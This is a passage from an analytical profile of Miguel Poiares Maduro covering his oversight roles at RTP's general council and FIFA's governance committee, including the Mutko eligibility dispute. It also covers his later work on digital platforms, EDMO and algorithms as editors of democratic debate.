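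The first test came within months, when RTP's board, led by Alberto da Ponte, bid about €15 million in late 2014 for three years of Champions League football. The government thought this excessive in a time of austerity, but the board answered to the council. According to Portugal Resident's *RTP 'unravels' over Champions League bid*, the council found that the board had breached "institutional loyalty" by keeping the details secret until the last moment, and proposed that the state dismiss the board. Maduro then had to call a meeting of RTP's sole shareholder, the state.

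In the government's favour, the council had its own reason to act, since a board that hides a large commitment from its supervisor gives it grounds for complaint, whatever ministers think of the price. Critics saw political pressure working through a supposedly independent body. The council was new, the government had just named two of its members, who had helped choose two more, and the result was what the government wanted.

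The outcome of the dispute favours the critics. TTR Data's *RTP's board will resign after submitting financial statements for 2014* reports that the government announced the three directors had decided to leave, taking into account the company's interests and the government's wishes. If the board answered only to the council, the government's wishes should not have affected that decision.

Later attacks on the council came from the left. In its bill *Altera a forma de designação do Conselho de Administração da RTP* (2019), the Left Bloc accused the council of prolonging one political project's influence over RTP and of doing nothing about the company's problems. It quoted RTP's unions, which had called the arrangement "a sick model" the year before. The bill would have abolished the council and let parliament elect RTP's president by simple majority, subject to a binding opinion from the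 Opinion Council. This was an odd way to limit government influence, since a government can usually command a simple majority. The council survived both this bill and another, reviewed by ERC (2019), that would have replaced it with a differently constituted one.

It does not control everything that matters for independence, since the board can still dismiss the head of news, as it did with António José Teixeira in 2025. Lusa (2025) reported that Teixeira accepted the decision as legitimate, although the regulator had to urge the board to follow the proper procedure.

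In November 2026 the complaint of political bias came from the other side. The council reappointed Nicolau Santos as RTP's president for 2027–2029, with four of six votes according to Observador's *Dupla Nicolau Santos e Hugo Figueiredo teve quatro votos para administração* (2026). Writing in the newspaper *Sol*, Ferreira attributed the decision to a left-wing majority and pointed out that state auditors had just found management failings at RTP (*Nicolau Santos reconduzido na RTP por maioria de esquerda no CGI*, 2026). Later that month the PSD, by then back in government, nominated Sofia Galvão, a lawyer who had been a secretary of state under the PSD, for a term running to the end of 2032. She will probably succeed the council's chair, whom the previous Socialist government named in 2021.

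Six-year terms were meant to leave a new government with overseers it did not choose, and to let its own nominees outlast it. The terms prevent a minister from replacing every member of the council at once, but they do not make the members non-partisan. Both left and right have now accused the council of serving their opponents.

### Vetting candidates at FIFA

Maduro went to FIFA after a corruption scandal in which US prosecutors charged 27 current and former officials of FIFA and its two regional confederations in the Americas. In February 2016 FIFA adopted new statutes and elected Gianni Infantino as president. Infantino personally approached Maduro, whom he had met only once, briefly, at a workshop. Maduro described what followed to the British House of Commons' Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee on 13 September 2017, in testimony transcribed in *Sports Governance* (2017).

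He chaired the Governance Committee, which supervised elections, and its Review Committee, which decided who could stand. Candidates filled in a questionnaire and a declaration. The committee had no power to investigate, so Maduro and his colleagues wrote rules for treating different kinds of evidence. If there were only allegations, they let the candidate stand and passed the case to FIFA's Ethics Committee. If a public prosecutor had brought formal charges, they excluded the candidate even without a conviction, because FIFA's credibility was at stake. Sometimes a candidate supplied the evidence. Maduro expected one candidate to deny taking money from a contender in an earlier presidential election, but when Maduro asked, the man said he had taken it as a private loan from a friend.

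Maduro's committee supervised elections in which some confederations appeared to obey a rule on women's representation while defeating its purpose. FIFA required each confederation to elect at least one woman to the FIFA Council, its main decision-making body. Several confederations created a single "female position" and put all the women up for it, so no more than one could win. UEFA, European football's governing body, changed its rules when Maduro objected. The Asian confederation resisted, and the head of its electoral commission told him that "all positions have already been agreed and negotiated". The committee could not annul an election, but it could threaten to declare the winners ineligible. It also banned telephones from voting booths and gave every delegate the same pen, because differently coloured ink had let organisers check how people voted.

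### The Mutko case

Vitaly Mutko was deputy prime minister of Russia, the host of the 2018 World Cup, and wanted another term on the FIFA Council. FIFA's code of ethics required political neutrality, and FIFA regularly acted against national associations whose governments interfered with them. Maduro thought it absurd that a minister's letter to an association counted as interference but a minister becoming its president did not.

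According to Maduro, Infantino raised concerns about the World Cup in January 2017 but didn't ask for a particular decision. FIFA's secretary general, Fatma Samoura, asked Maduro to delay a letter to Mutko until after she had visited Russia, and the committee agreed. She later flew to Brussels with the head of FIFA's audit committee, another supposedly independent body. Maduro said she told him there that they had to find a way to declare Mutko eligible, or the World Cup would be a disaster and Infantino's presidency would be in question. He answered that if FIFA wanted political considerations to prevail, it should write that into its rules.

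The committee excluded Mutko in March. Infantino then wrote that this violated the rule of law, because FIFA had never applied the rule in this way and was now doing so retroactively. Maduro replied that the rule already existed and that FIFA had been wrong not to apply it. Infantino's point has some force, since officials had long relied on the old practice. But the committee was deciding on a new candidacy, not punishing Mutko for the past, and it had invited him to respond first.

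### Removal and FIFA's account

In May 2017, after Maduro had served less than a year, FIFA's congress in Bahrain replaced him with Mukul Mudgal, an Indian judge. It also replaced the heads of both chambers of the Ethics Committee, Cornel Borbély and Hans-Joachim Eckert. Inside World Football's *Axed FIFA governance chief Maduro to take centrestage in UK parliament* reported that Navi Pillay, a former UN human rights commissioner, and Ron Popper, a specialist in corporate human rights, resigned from the Governance Committee in protest. Joseph Weiler, a law professor in New York, also left and filed an ethics complaint against FIFA's leaders.

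Maduro told the British MPs that FIFA had "a system of rules without the rule of law". He thought Infantino had wanted reform but chose political survival when the confederations turned against independent scrutiny. Brasseur (2017) wrote in *Good football governance*, a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, that Maduro had lost his post after refusing to give way over Mutko. But Maduro told the MPs that he did not want to link his removal to one decision, and described a general discontent, including over the Asian elections.

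According to FourFourTwo's *Maduro Mutko claims dismissed by FIFA*, FIFA replied that Maduro had been in regular contact with its staff, sometimes on his own initiative, that such exchanges were normal, and that calling them undue influence was "factually incorrect". Infantino told Brasseur that he had owed Maduro his honest opinion, given what was at stake for the World Cup, and that FIFA had carried out the decision. FIFA said it made the replacements because it wanted more geographical and gender diversity. In a longer rebuttal, FIFA (2018) noted that four of the five previous chairs of its independent and judicial bodies had been Swiss or German, and defended the new ones as more distinguished. Eckert's successor was Vassilios Skouris, who had been president of the Court of Justice while Maduro was Advocate General there.

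The two sides largely agree that the conversations took place but disagree about whether they amounted to pressure. FIFA is right that Mutko stayed off the Council, so any pressure failed. Its diversity explanation for the replacements is weaker. Diversity could justify choosing an Indian judge over a Portuguese lawyer when a term ends, but it does not explain why FIFA replaced so many overseers at once with so little warning. Brasseur found that 13 of the 15 members of the Ethics Committee had gone and that its outgoing chairs had learned of the plan only a couple of days before the congress.

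FIFA's rebuttal also supports Maduro's main point, probably unintentionally. According to the rebuttal, the confederations proposed committee candidates, agreed a list with FIFA and sent it to the FIFA Council, which approved it unanimously before the congress voted. FIFA presents this as democratic, but the Governance Committee vetted candidates for the Council and policed the confederations' elections, so the people it oversaw were choosing its members. This could weaken the committee even if nobody intended revenge, since the congress could decline to renew Maduro's appointment without finding fault with him.

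### His proposals for sport

Before Maduro left, the committee had asked the FIFA Council to extend the duty to disclose conflicts of interest and to tighten the independence criteria for members of FIFA's judicial bodies. The Council adopted neither proposal. Maduro had also planned rules on campaign finance, because nobody had to disclose who funded a FIFA presidential campaign, which he estimated cost more than £1 million.

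By September 2017 he had concluded that FIFA would not reform without outside pressure. He regarded it as a private institution with powers close to those of a state, which recalls his argument in *Viking* that private bodies should answer for power that others cannot escape. He proposed that public authorities let FIFA operate in their territory only if it had independent supervisory bodies with their own staff. Members of these bodies would serve non-renewable terms, so they would have no reason to please those who decide on reappointments. He also suggested that an international authority might have to review sports bodies' decisions, at least at first.

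A single country could not impose this, because FIFA would exclude it from competition. Maduro thought that only the United States, the EU or countries co-operating in a forum such as the G20 had enough bargaining power. He said that FIFA could threaten to exclude Portugal, but not France, Germany, Italy and Spain together. His example of the EU's power was *Bosman* (1995), in which the Court of Justice applied the free movement rules to football transfers and to limits on foreign players.

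His own early work suggests an objection. He had criticised national parliaments for neglecting outsiders, yet EU conditions would in effect also govern national associations in Africa and Asia, which have no vote in the EU. Agreement in a wider forum would reduce the problem but would be much harder to reach. He returned to the subject in a 2019 article on the transnational governance of sport, written with Ioannis Galariotis and Benedita Menezes Queiroz.

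Brasseur agreed with much of Maduro's diagnosis and wanted people outside FIFA to put forward candidates for its supervisory bodies. She also recommended that sports organisations expressly ban members of governments from their decision-making bodies. That supports Maduro's view of what the rule ought to be, but suggests that the existing text was less clear than he thought. The Council of Europe's assembly, PACE, then asked the EU to consider an independent observatory for football governance. The observatory would assess FIFA and UEFA but have no power over them, and so fall well short of the conditions Maduro had in mind.

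### Political commentary

Maduro has since become a regular political commentator, including on RTP, and in 2022 he coordinated the PSD's proposals for revising the constitution. RTP's *Entrevista a Passos Coelho. Poiares Maduro discorda de estratégia política* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he publicly disagreed with Passos Coelho's political strategy, saying he saw no shared ideology between the PSD and Chega, the radical-right party led by André Ventura. He repeated his opposition to a coalition between the two parties later that month, according to Tavares-Teles's *Poiares Maduro vê condições cada vez mais difíceis para o diálogo*.

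## Work in Florence and Lisbon, and the turn to digital platforms

Maduro took up his first two posts devoted to digital questions in August and September 2020, when he was 53. Until then, almost everything he had published was about courts, markets and constitutions, and he had only occasionally shown an interest in the internet.

### Early signs

At Nova, Maduro directed a programme on new technologies and the law. From 1998 to 2003 he also edited Jurist Europe, an internet portal on European law, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. This early use of the web to publish law is weak evidence that he saw the web as something to regulate.

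Maduro was one of four members of the European Commission's High Level Group on Media Freedom and Pluralism. The others were the former Latvian president Vaira Vīķe-Freiberga, who chaired it, the former German justice minister Herta Däubler-Gmelin, and Ben Hammersley, a British technology writer. Their report of January 2013 annoyed much of the British press by proposing media councils that could fine newspapers. Its ideas for the internet got less attention. The group wanted EU law to guarantee net neutrality, the rule that network operators must carry all traffic on equal terms. It asked competition authorities to monitor the companies through which people reach information online and to stop dominant ones from restricting pluralism. It also worried that automatic filtering would feed people news on subjects they already liked, from viewpoints they already shared.

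Outsiders can't tell which of these ideas were Maduro's, and Hammersley was the obvious source of some. But one of them, using competition law to protect pluralism, reappeared in a lecture Maduro gave thirteen years later.

In 2016, after leaving the government, Poiares Maduro gave expert testimony to a European Parliament working group on the digital single market, the EU's plan to remove national barriers to online trade. The subject fell within his existing specialty, free movement.

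### The posts, and how far he changed subject

While Maduro ran the Global Governance Programme at the European University Institute in Florence, much of his writing was about the euro crisis, including 2012 working papers on the EU's new budget treaty and on democratic control of the currency. He returned to the institute in 2015 and later directed its School of Transnational Governance.

He then moved to the Catholic University in Lisbon. His *Curriculum Vitae* calls the new post the Vieira de Almeida chair, after the law firm that sponsors it, but its full title specifies that it is a chair in digital governance (Católica Global School of Law, *VdA Chair in Digital Governance*, 2020). He presented the chair on 29 October 2020 with a lecture on democracy in the pandemic, the subject of a book he had just edited with Paul Kahn of Yale. The school announced that Marta Cartabia, a former president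 of the Italian Constitutional Court, would comment. His twelve-hour course, outlined in the school's *Digital Governance*, had three case studies: contact tracing, wearable devices and digital health. These are questions of digital governance, but they concern health data more than public debate.

The *Curriculum Vitae*, dated June 2021, shows that Maduro's turn to digital platforms was recent. It lists seven fields of specialisation, including sports governance and social innovation, which he had picked up at FIFA and in government. He had therefore added fields as his work changed, but nine months into the EDMO post he had not added a digital one. None of the listed publications deals with platforms either. He prepared the document for Vista Alegre Atlantis, a Portuguese porcelain maker whose shareholders presumably had no special interest in social media. But the list is thorough enough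 to go back to a 1991 article on job security, so he would probably have included an article on platforms if he had written one.

Maduro became dean of Católica Global School of Law in January 2022. Católica Global School of Law (2022) named him as coordinator of the master's programme in European and global law, while the new executive dean, Tito Rendas, helped to coordinate the master's programme on the digital economy. The school then used money from another law firm, PLMJ, to appoint Giovanni De Gregorio, author of the monograph *Digital Constitutionalism in Europe* (2022). De Gregorio also joined working groups drafting the EU's code of practice on generative AI (Católica Global School of Law, *PLMJ Chair in Law and Technology*). Maduro has thus built a centre for digital law in which younger colleagues do much of the specialist work. He began a new term as dean in November 2025, with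 De Gregorio as one of his deputies (Universidade Católica Portuguesa, *Law School leadership takes office for the 2025-2028 term*, 2025).

Several of his biographies also describe him as a regular visiting professor at Yale Law School. The *Curriculum Vitae* dates his teaching there to 2010 and 2011–2013. Yale Law School's *Administration and Faculty* for 2026–27 does not list him among its teachers.

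His own scholarship on platforms is mostly still to come. In April 2026 he was preparing *Editing Democracy*, which would be his first book on the subject.

### How EDMO works

EDMO studies and counters disinformation but has no power to remove it. The School of Transnational Governance leads the project and the Commission funds it, according to the European University Institute. Fact-checkers, academics and media-literacy groups do most of the daily work together in 15 regional hubs. Each hub checks claims circulating in its own languages, and the central team collects the results so that researchers can see when the same story appears in several countries. In October 2026, the hub BROD found that a video supposedly showing football fans cheering for the Romanian politician Georgescu actually showed AC Milan supporters cheering for their club. EDMO also trains teachers and others in media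 literacy, studies platform policy and has a task force for elections.

The network's Executive Board, made up of people from the partner institutions, ensures that the project's tasks are carried out. It also sets strategic direction and oversees the main programmes, according to EDMO BELUX's *Prof. Dr. Trisha Meyer elected to the European Digital Media Observatory*. Meyer was elected to the board in February 2026 to represent the hubs. An Advisory Council of independent experts advises on strategy and, as EDMO puts it, "observes" whether the board follows the project's guidelines and principles.

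The chair therefore leads a board whose members answer to other institutions, and can influence what the network studies and how it presents itself. Neither the chair nor the board can order a platform to delete a post or change an algorithm. The Commission and national regulators enforce the Digital Services Act. Chairing the board gave Maduro's views on platforms some extra weight, but they were his own proposals, not EDMO rules.

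Maduro no longer chairs EDMO. His LinkedIn profile, *Miguel Poiares Maduro*, listed the post as current in the spring of 2025. By September 2026, Paolo Cesarini, who had worked on disinformation policy as a Commission official, was signing EDMO's monthly overview as chair. He had begun doing so no later than *Merchants of False Hopes and History Hackers* (2026).

### Algorithms as editors

In October 2023, Maduro opened the academic year at the University of Coimbra's economics faculty with a lecture on democracy in a digital world. He argued that people take political positions based on the information and opinions they see, and that social networks increasingly determine what they see. Algorithms were replacing journalists as the editors of public debate, which he counted among the greatest risks of the digital world. He wanted serious, credible and pluralist ways of editing debate online,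 and regulation that would hold platforms to the constitutional principles that already govern debate elsewhere, such as freedom of expression, pluralism and truth.

Maduro treated automation as part of the problem in Coimbra, whereas in his *Google France* opinion of 2009 he had counted the automatic ranking of search results in favour of Google's neutrality.

The two positions can largely be reconciled. Unlike a search engine, which responds to a subject the user has chosen, a social network's feed chooses subjects for its users. In the 2009 opinion, he also concluded that Google's advertising service, though also automatic, was not neutral, because Google had a financial interest in users clicking particular links. A network that earns money by holding people's attention has a similar interest in showing them whatever holds it. His earlier test, applied to a feed, would probably give the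 answer he reached in 2023.

But he had also relied on the idea that a ranking can be objective, which is hard to reconcile with calling algorithms editors. Lilian Edwards was right to call a ranking a company's opinion, and Maduro has in effect moved towards her view. She concluded from it that platforms should keep their protection from liability, while he came to want more duties for them.

His use of history also changed. In 2009 he had brought up printing in Google's defence. In Coimbra he made the comparison again and added that the digital revolution was spreading information and ideas, but not knowledge. The word "neutral" came up again in the title of Polish Radio's *Neutral algorithms* (2024), a 48-minute interview with him as head of EDMO.

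### Editing Democracy

Maduro gave the fullest version of his argument so far in a lecture at the Panthéon-Assas university in Paris on 23 April 2026, which the student Korneel Persoon summarised in Assas International's *Chair of Democracy 2026* (2026). He began with a decline in support for democracy across the generations that came of age after the Second World War. The share who regard democratic government as fundamental to their way of life has fallen from about 73 to 45 per cent. Because similar trends appear in many countries, he ruled out country-specific explanations.

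Poiares Maduro looked at what representative democracy needs to work. Citizens have to be able to form political preferences and communicate them. They also need some agreement on what counts as a fact and on the terms on which they disagree. Parties, newspapers, unions, universities, courts and other intermediaries produce these conditions, and he calls this work "editing democracy".

In his account, several changes have weakened these intermediaries. Politics has become transnational, while parties and parliaments have remained largely national. Far more information now reaches people, and it moves faster, so they react emotionally where they might once have deliberated. Readers once chose from a wide range of news outlets, but debate has moved to a few platforms, each with its own algorithm. Opponents become enemies, in what the summary calls "a civil war without weapons".

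The figures are not enough to support the argument. A gap between generations cannot show that platforms caused the decline, and a shared cause such as the financial crisis could also explain parallel trends in different countries. Maduro blames globalisation as well as technology. But his remedies are aimed at the platforms, so how much the remedies could achieve depends on how much of the damage platforms did.

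Poiares Maduro proposed that the law treat platforms as public entities, because they in effect regulate the public arena, and that users be able to choose between different algorithms on the same platform. He named two legal tools, both older than the Digital Services Act. One is *Bosman*, the football ruling he had already cited in the debate about FIFA, which he used here as a precedent for applying EU law to private bodies that regulate. The other is Article 102 of the EU treaty, which bans companies from abusing a dominant position.

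Neither free movement law nor competition law fits easily. In *Bosman*, transfer rules kept a footballer from working in another member state. A citizen whose post the algorithm ranks low has usually lost no such freedom, so a court would need a further step to get from protecting free movement to protecting free debate. Under Article 102, an authority has to define a market, prove dominance and identify an abuse, and a narrow range of opinions is not a standard form of abuse. The Court showed some flexibility in *Meta Platforms* (2023), where it allowed a competition authority to consider breaches of data protection law when deciding whether Facebook had abused its position. A case based on pluralism would have to go much further. The students and professors in Paris also asked whether the plan was feasible in the current geopolitical climate.

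### Free speech and the choice of algorithm

Opponents of platform regulation fear that governments will use it to control lawful speech. In a July 2025 report, the Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee argued that the Digital Services Act pushes companies to censor speech far beyond Europe, because platforms tend to apply one set of rules everywhere. The closest Maduro's Coimbra lecture comes to an answer is to include freedom of expression among the principles he wants platforms to respect. The Act similarly requires platforms to have regard to freedom of expression when they enforce their own terms.

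That answer is weakest on truth. Democratic constitutions generally let people say false things about politics and punish only particular kinds of falsehood, such as defamation. If platforms had a general duty of truth, online debate would face stricter rules than offline debate, which is not what Maduro says he wants. He may have meant only that editing should follow credible procedures, as it does at good newspapers. But a regulator who read the principle literally could use it to demand much more.

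His descriptions of a platform as an editor and as a public authority are also in tension. An editor can select content and be as partisan as readers will tolerate, while a public authority has to treat lawful opinions even-handedly. If the law treated a social network as a public authority, the network might have to carry lawful disinformation that it can now remove or push down the feed.

Maduro's best answer to this difficulty is to let users choose their algorithm. Officials then don't have to decide what is true, and no company decides for everyone what is worth seeing. The Digital Services Act already applies the idea in a limited way by requiring the largest platforms to offer at least one way of ranking content that does not rely on a profile of the user. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama has argued for a broader version, known as middleware, in which outside companies would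 supply the filters. The social network Bluesky lets its users pick feeds that other people have built.

If the platform writes all the alternative algorithms, users choose between its own products. If outsiders write them, the platform has to give those outsiders data, which brings privacy problems. Many users would probably also keep the setting they started with. Choice addresses Maduro's complaint about concentration, but a more serious problem for him is that it may worsen disagreement about facts. People who already disagree about what happened could each select an algorithm that confirms their version. A wide choice of newspapers did not prevent this either, but newspapers employed journalists with some shared standards, and Maduro has not yet explained what would give competing algorithms similar standards.

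Maduro has said little about artificial intelligence as such. The algorithms he criticises are those that rank and recommend, and the summary of the Paris lecture does not mention systems that generate text or pictures. At the ceremony for his new term as dean, the university's rector spoke about the disruption AI was causing, and the head of the Lisbon school talked about adapting teaching to it. Maduro's reported remarks were about cooperation between the schools, a wider range of courses and research.

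EDMO has had to deal with generative AI more directly, at least since he left the chair. The October 2026 newsletter that introduced Cesarini's *The Factory of Discord* (2026) also linked to fact-checks of an AI-made photograph of an elderly couple being robbed and of AI videos alleging fraud in a postal vote. Giving users a choice of algorithm would do little against a convincing fake, which can spread under any system that ranks content by how much interest it attracts.

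### Who pays, and who sits at the table

Another criticism concerns the organisations that anti-disinformation bodies work with and take money from. Platforms helped write the original commitments in the EU's code of practice on disinformation. Under the 2022 version, EDMO sat with the platforms, the Commission and media regulators on the task force that kept the code up to date. In 2021 Google promised €25 million over five years to the European Media and Information Fund, which the European University Institute and the Gulbenkian Foundation in Lisbon set up to pay for fact-checking and research. Maduro had run a school at the institute and headed the foundation's Future Forum.

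Researchers have good reason to cooperate with platforms, which hold the data they need. The fund also left the choice of projects to others. But a company that pays for research into its field and helps draft the promises that others judge it by has influence, even if it never asks for a favour. The code is also voluntary, so signatories can leave it, as Twitter did in 2023. The binding principles Maduro calls for would at least avoid that weakness.

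The sponsorship of his chair raises a milder version of the same worry. João Vieira de Almeida, the firm's senior partner, called it "a unique opportunity to invest" in exploring new digital challenges. Commercial law firms have clients affected by digital rules, and they earn fees from complicated regulation whichever side they advise. Maduro's *Curriculum Vitae* also lists legal consultancy for the Commission, governments, law firms and unnamed multinational companies. But he favors treating platforms as public entities and using competition law against them, positions that large technology companies would not pay for. If the sponsorship has an effect, it is more likely to influence which subjects the school teaches than what he concludes.

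The Commission's funding of EDMO is a concern that is harder to dismiss. The Commission enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms and needs evidence about disinformation to do so. A network that depends on Commission grants might hesitate to report that the policy is failing or that officials have exaggerated the problem. EDMO's ties with EU policy have become even closer. In *The European Centre for Democratic Resilience launches the pilot phase* (2026), EDMO welcomed a new EU platform for outside organisations and said it was honoured to contribute.

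At RTP and FIFA, Maduro wanted supervisors whom the supervised body could not replace at will. EDMO meets that standard with respect to the platforms, which neither appoint its board nor pay for its core work, but not with respect to the Commission, which can decline to renew its funding. Its internal roles were not always clearly separate either. FCT's *The Portuguese Presidency of the Governing Board of the European University Institute* (2025) records that Maduro presided over that board in 2025. For at least part of that year he also chaired EDMO, which one of the institute's schools leads. Both roles were public, and a university's governing board does not run its research projects, but at FIFA he would probably have asked anyone holding two such roles to give one up.
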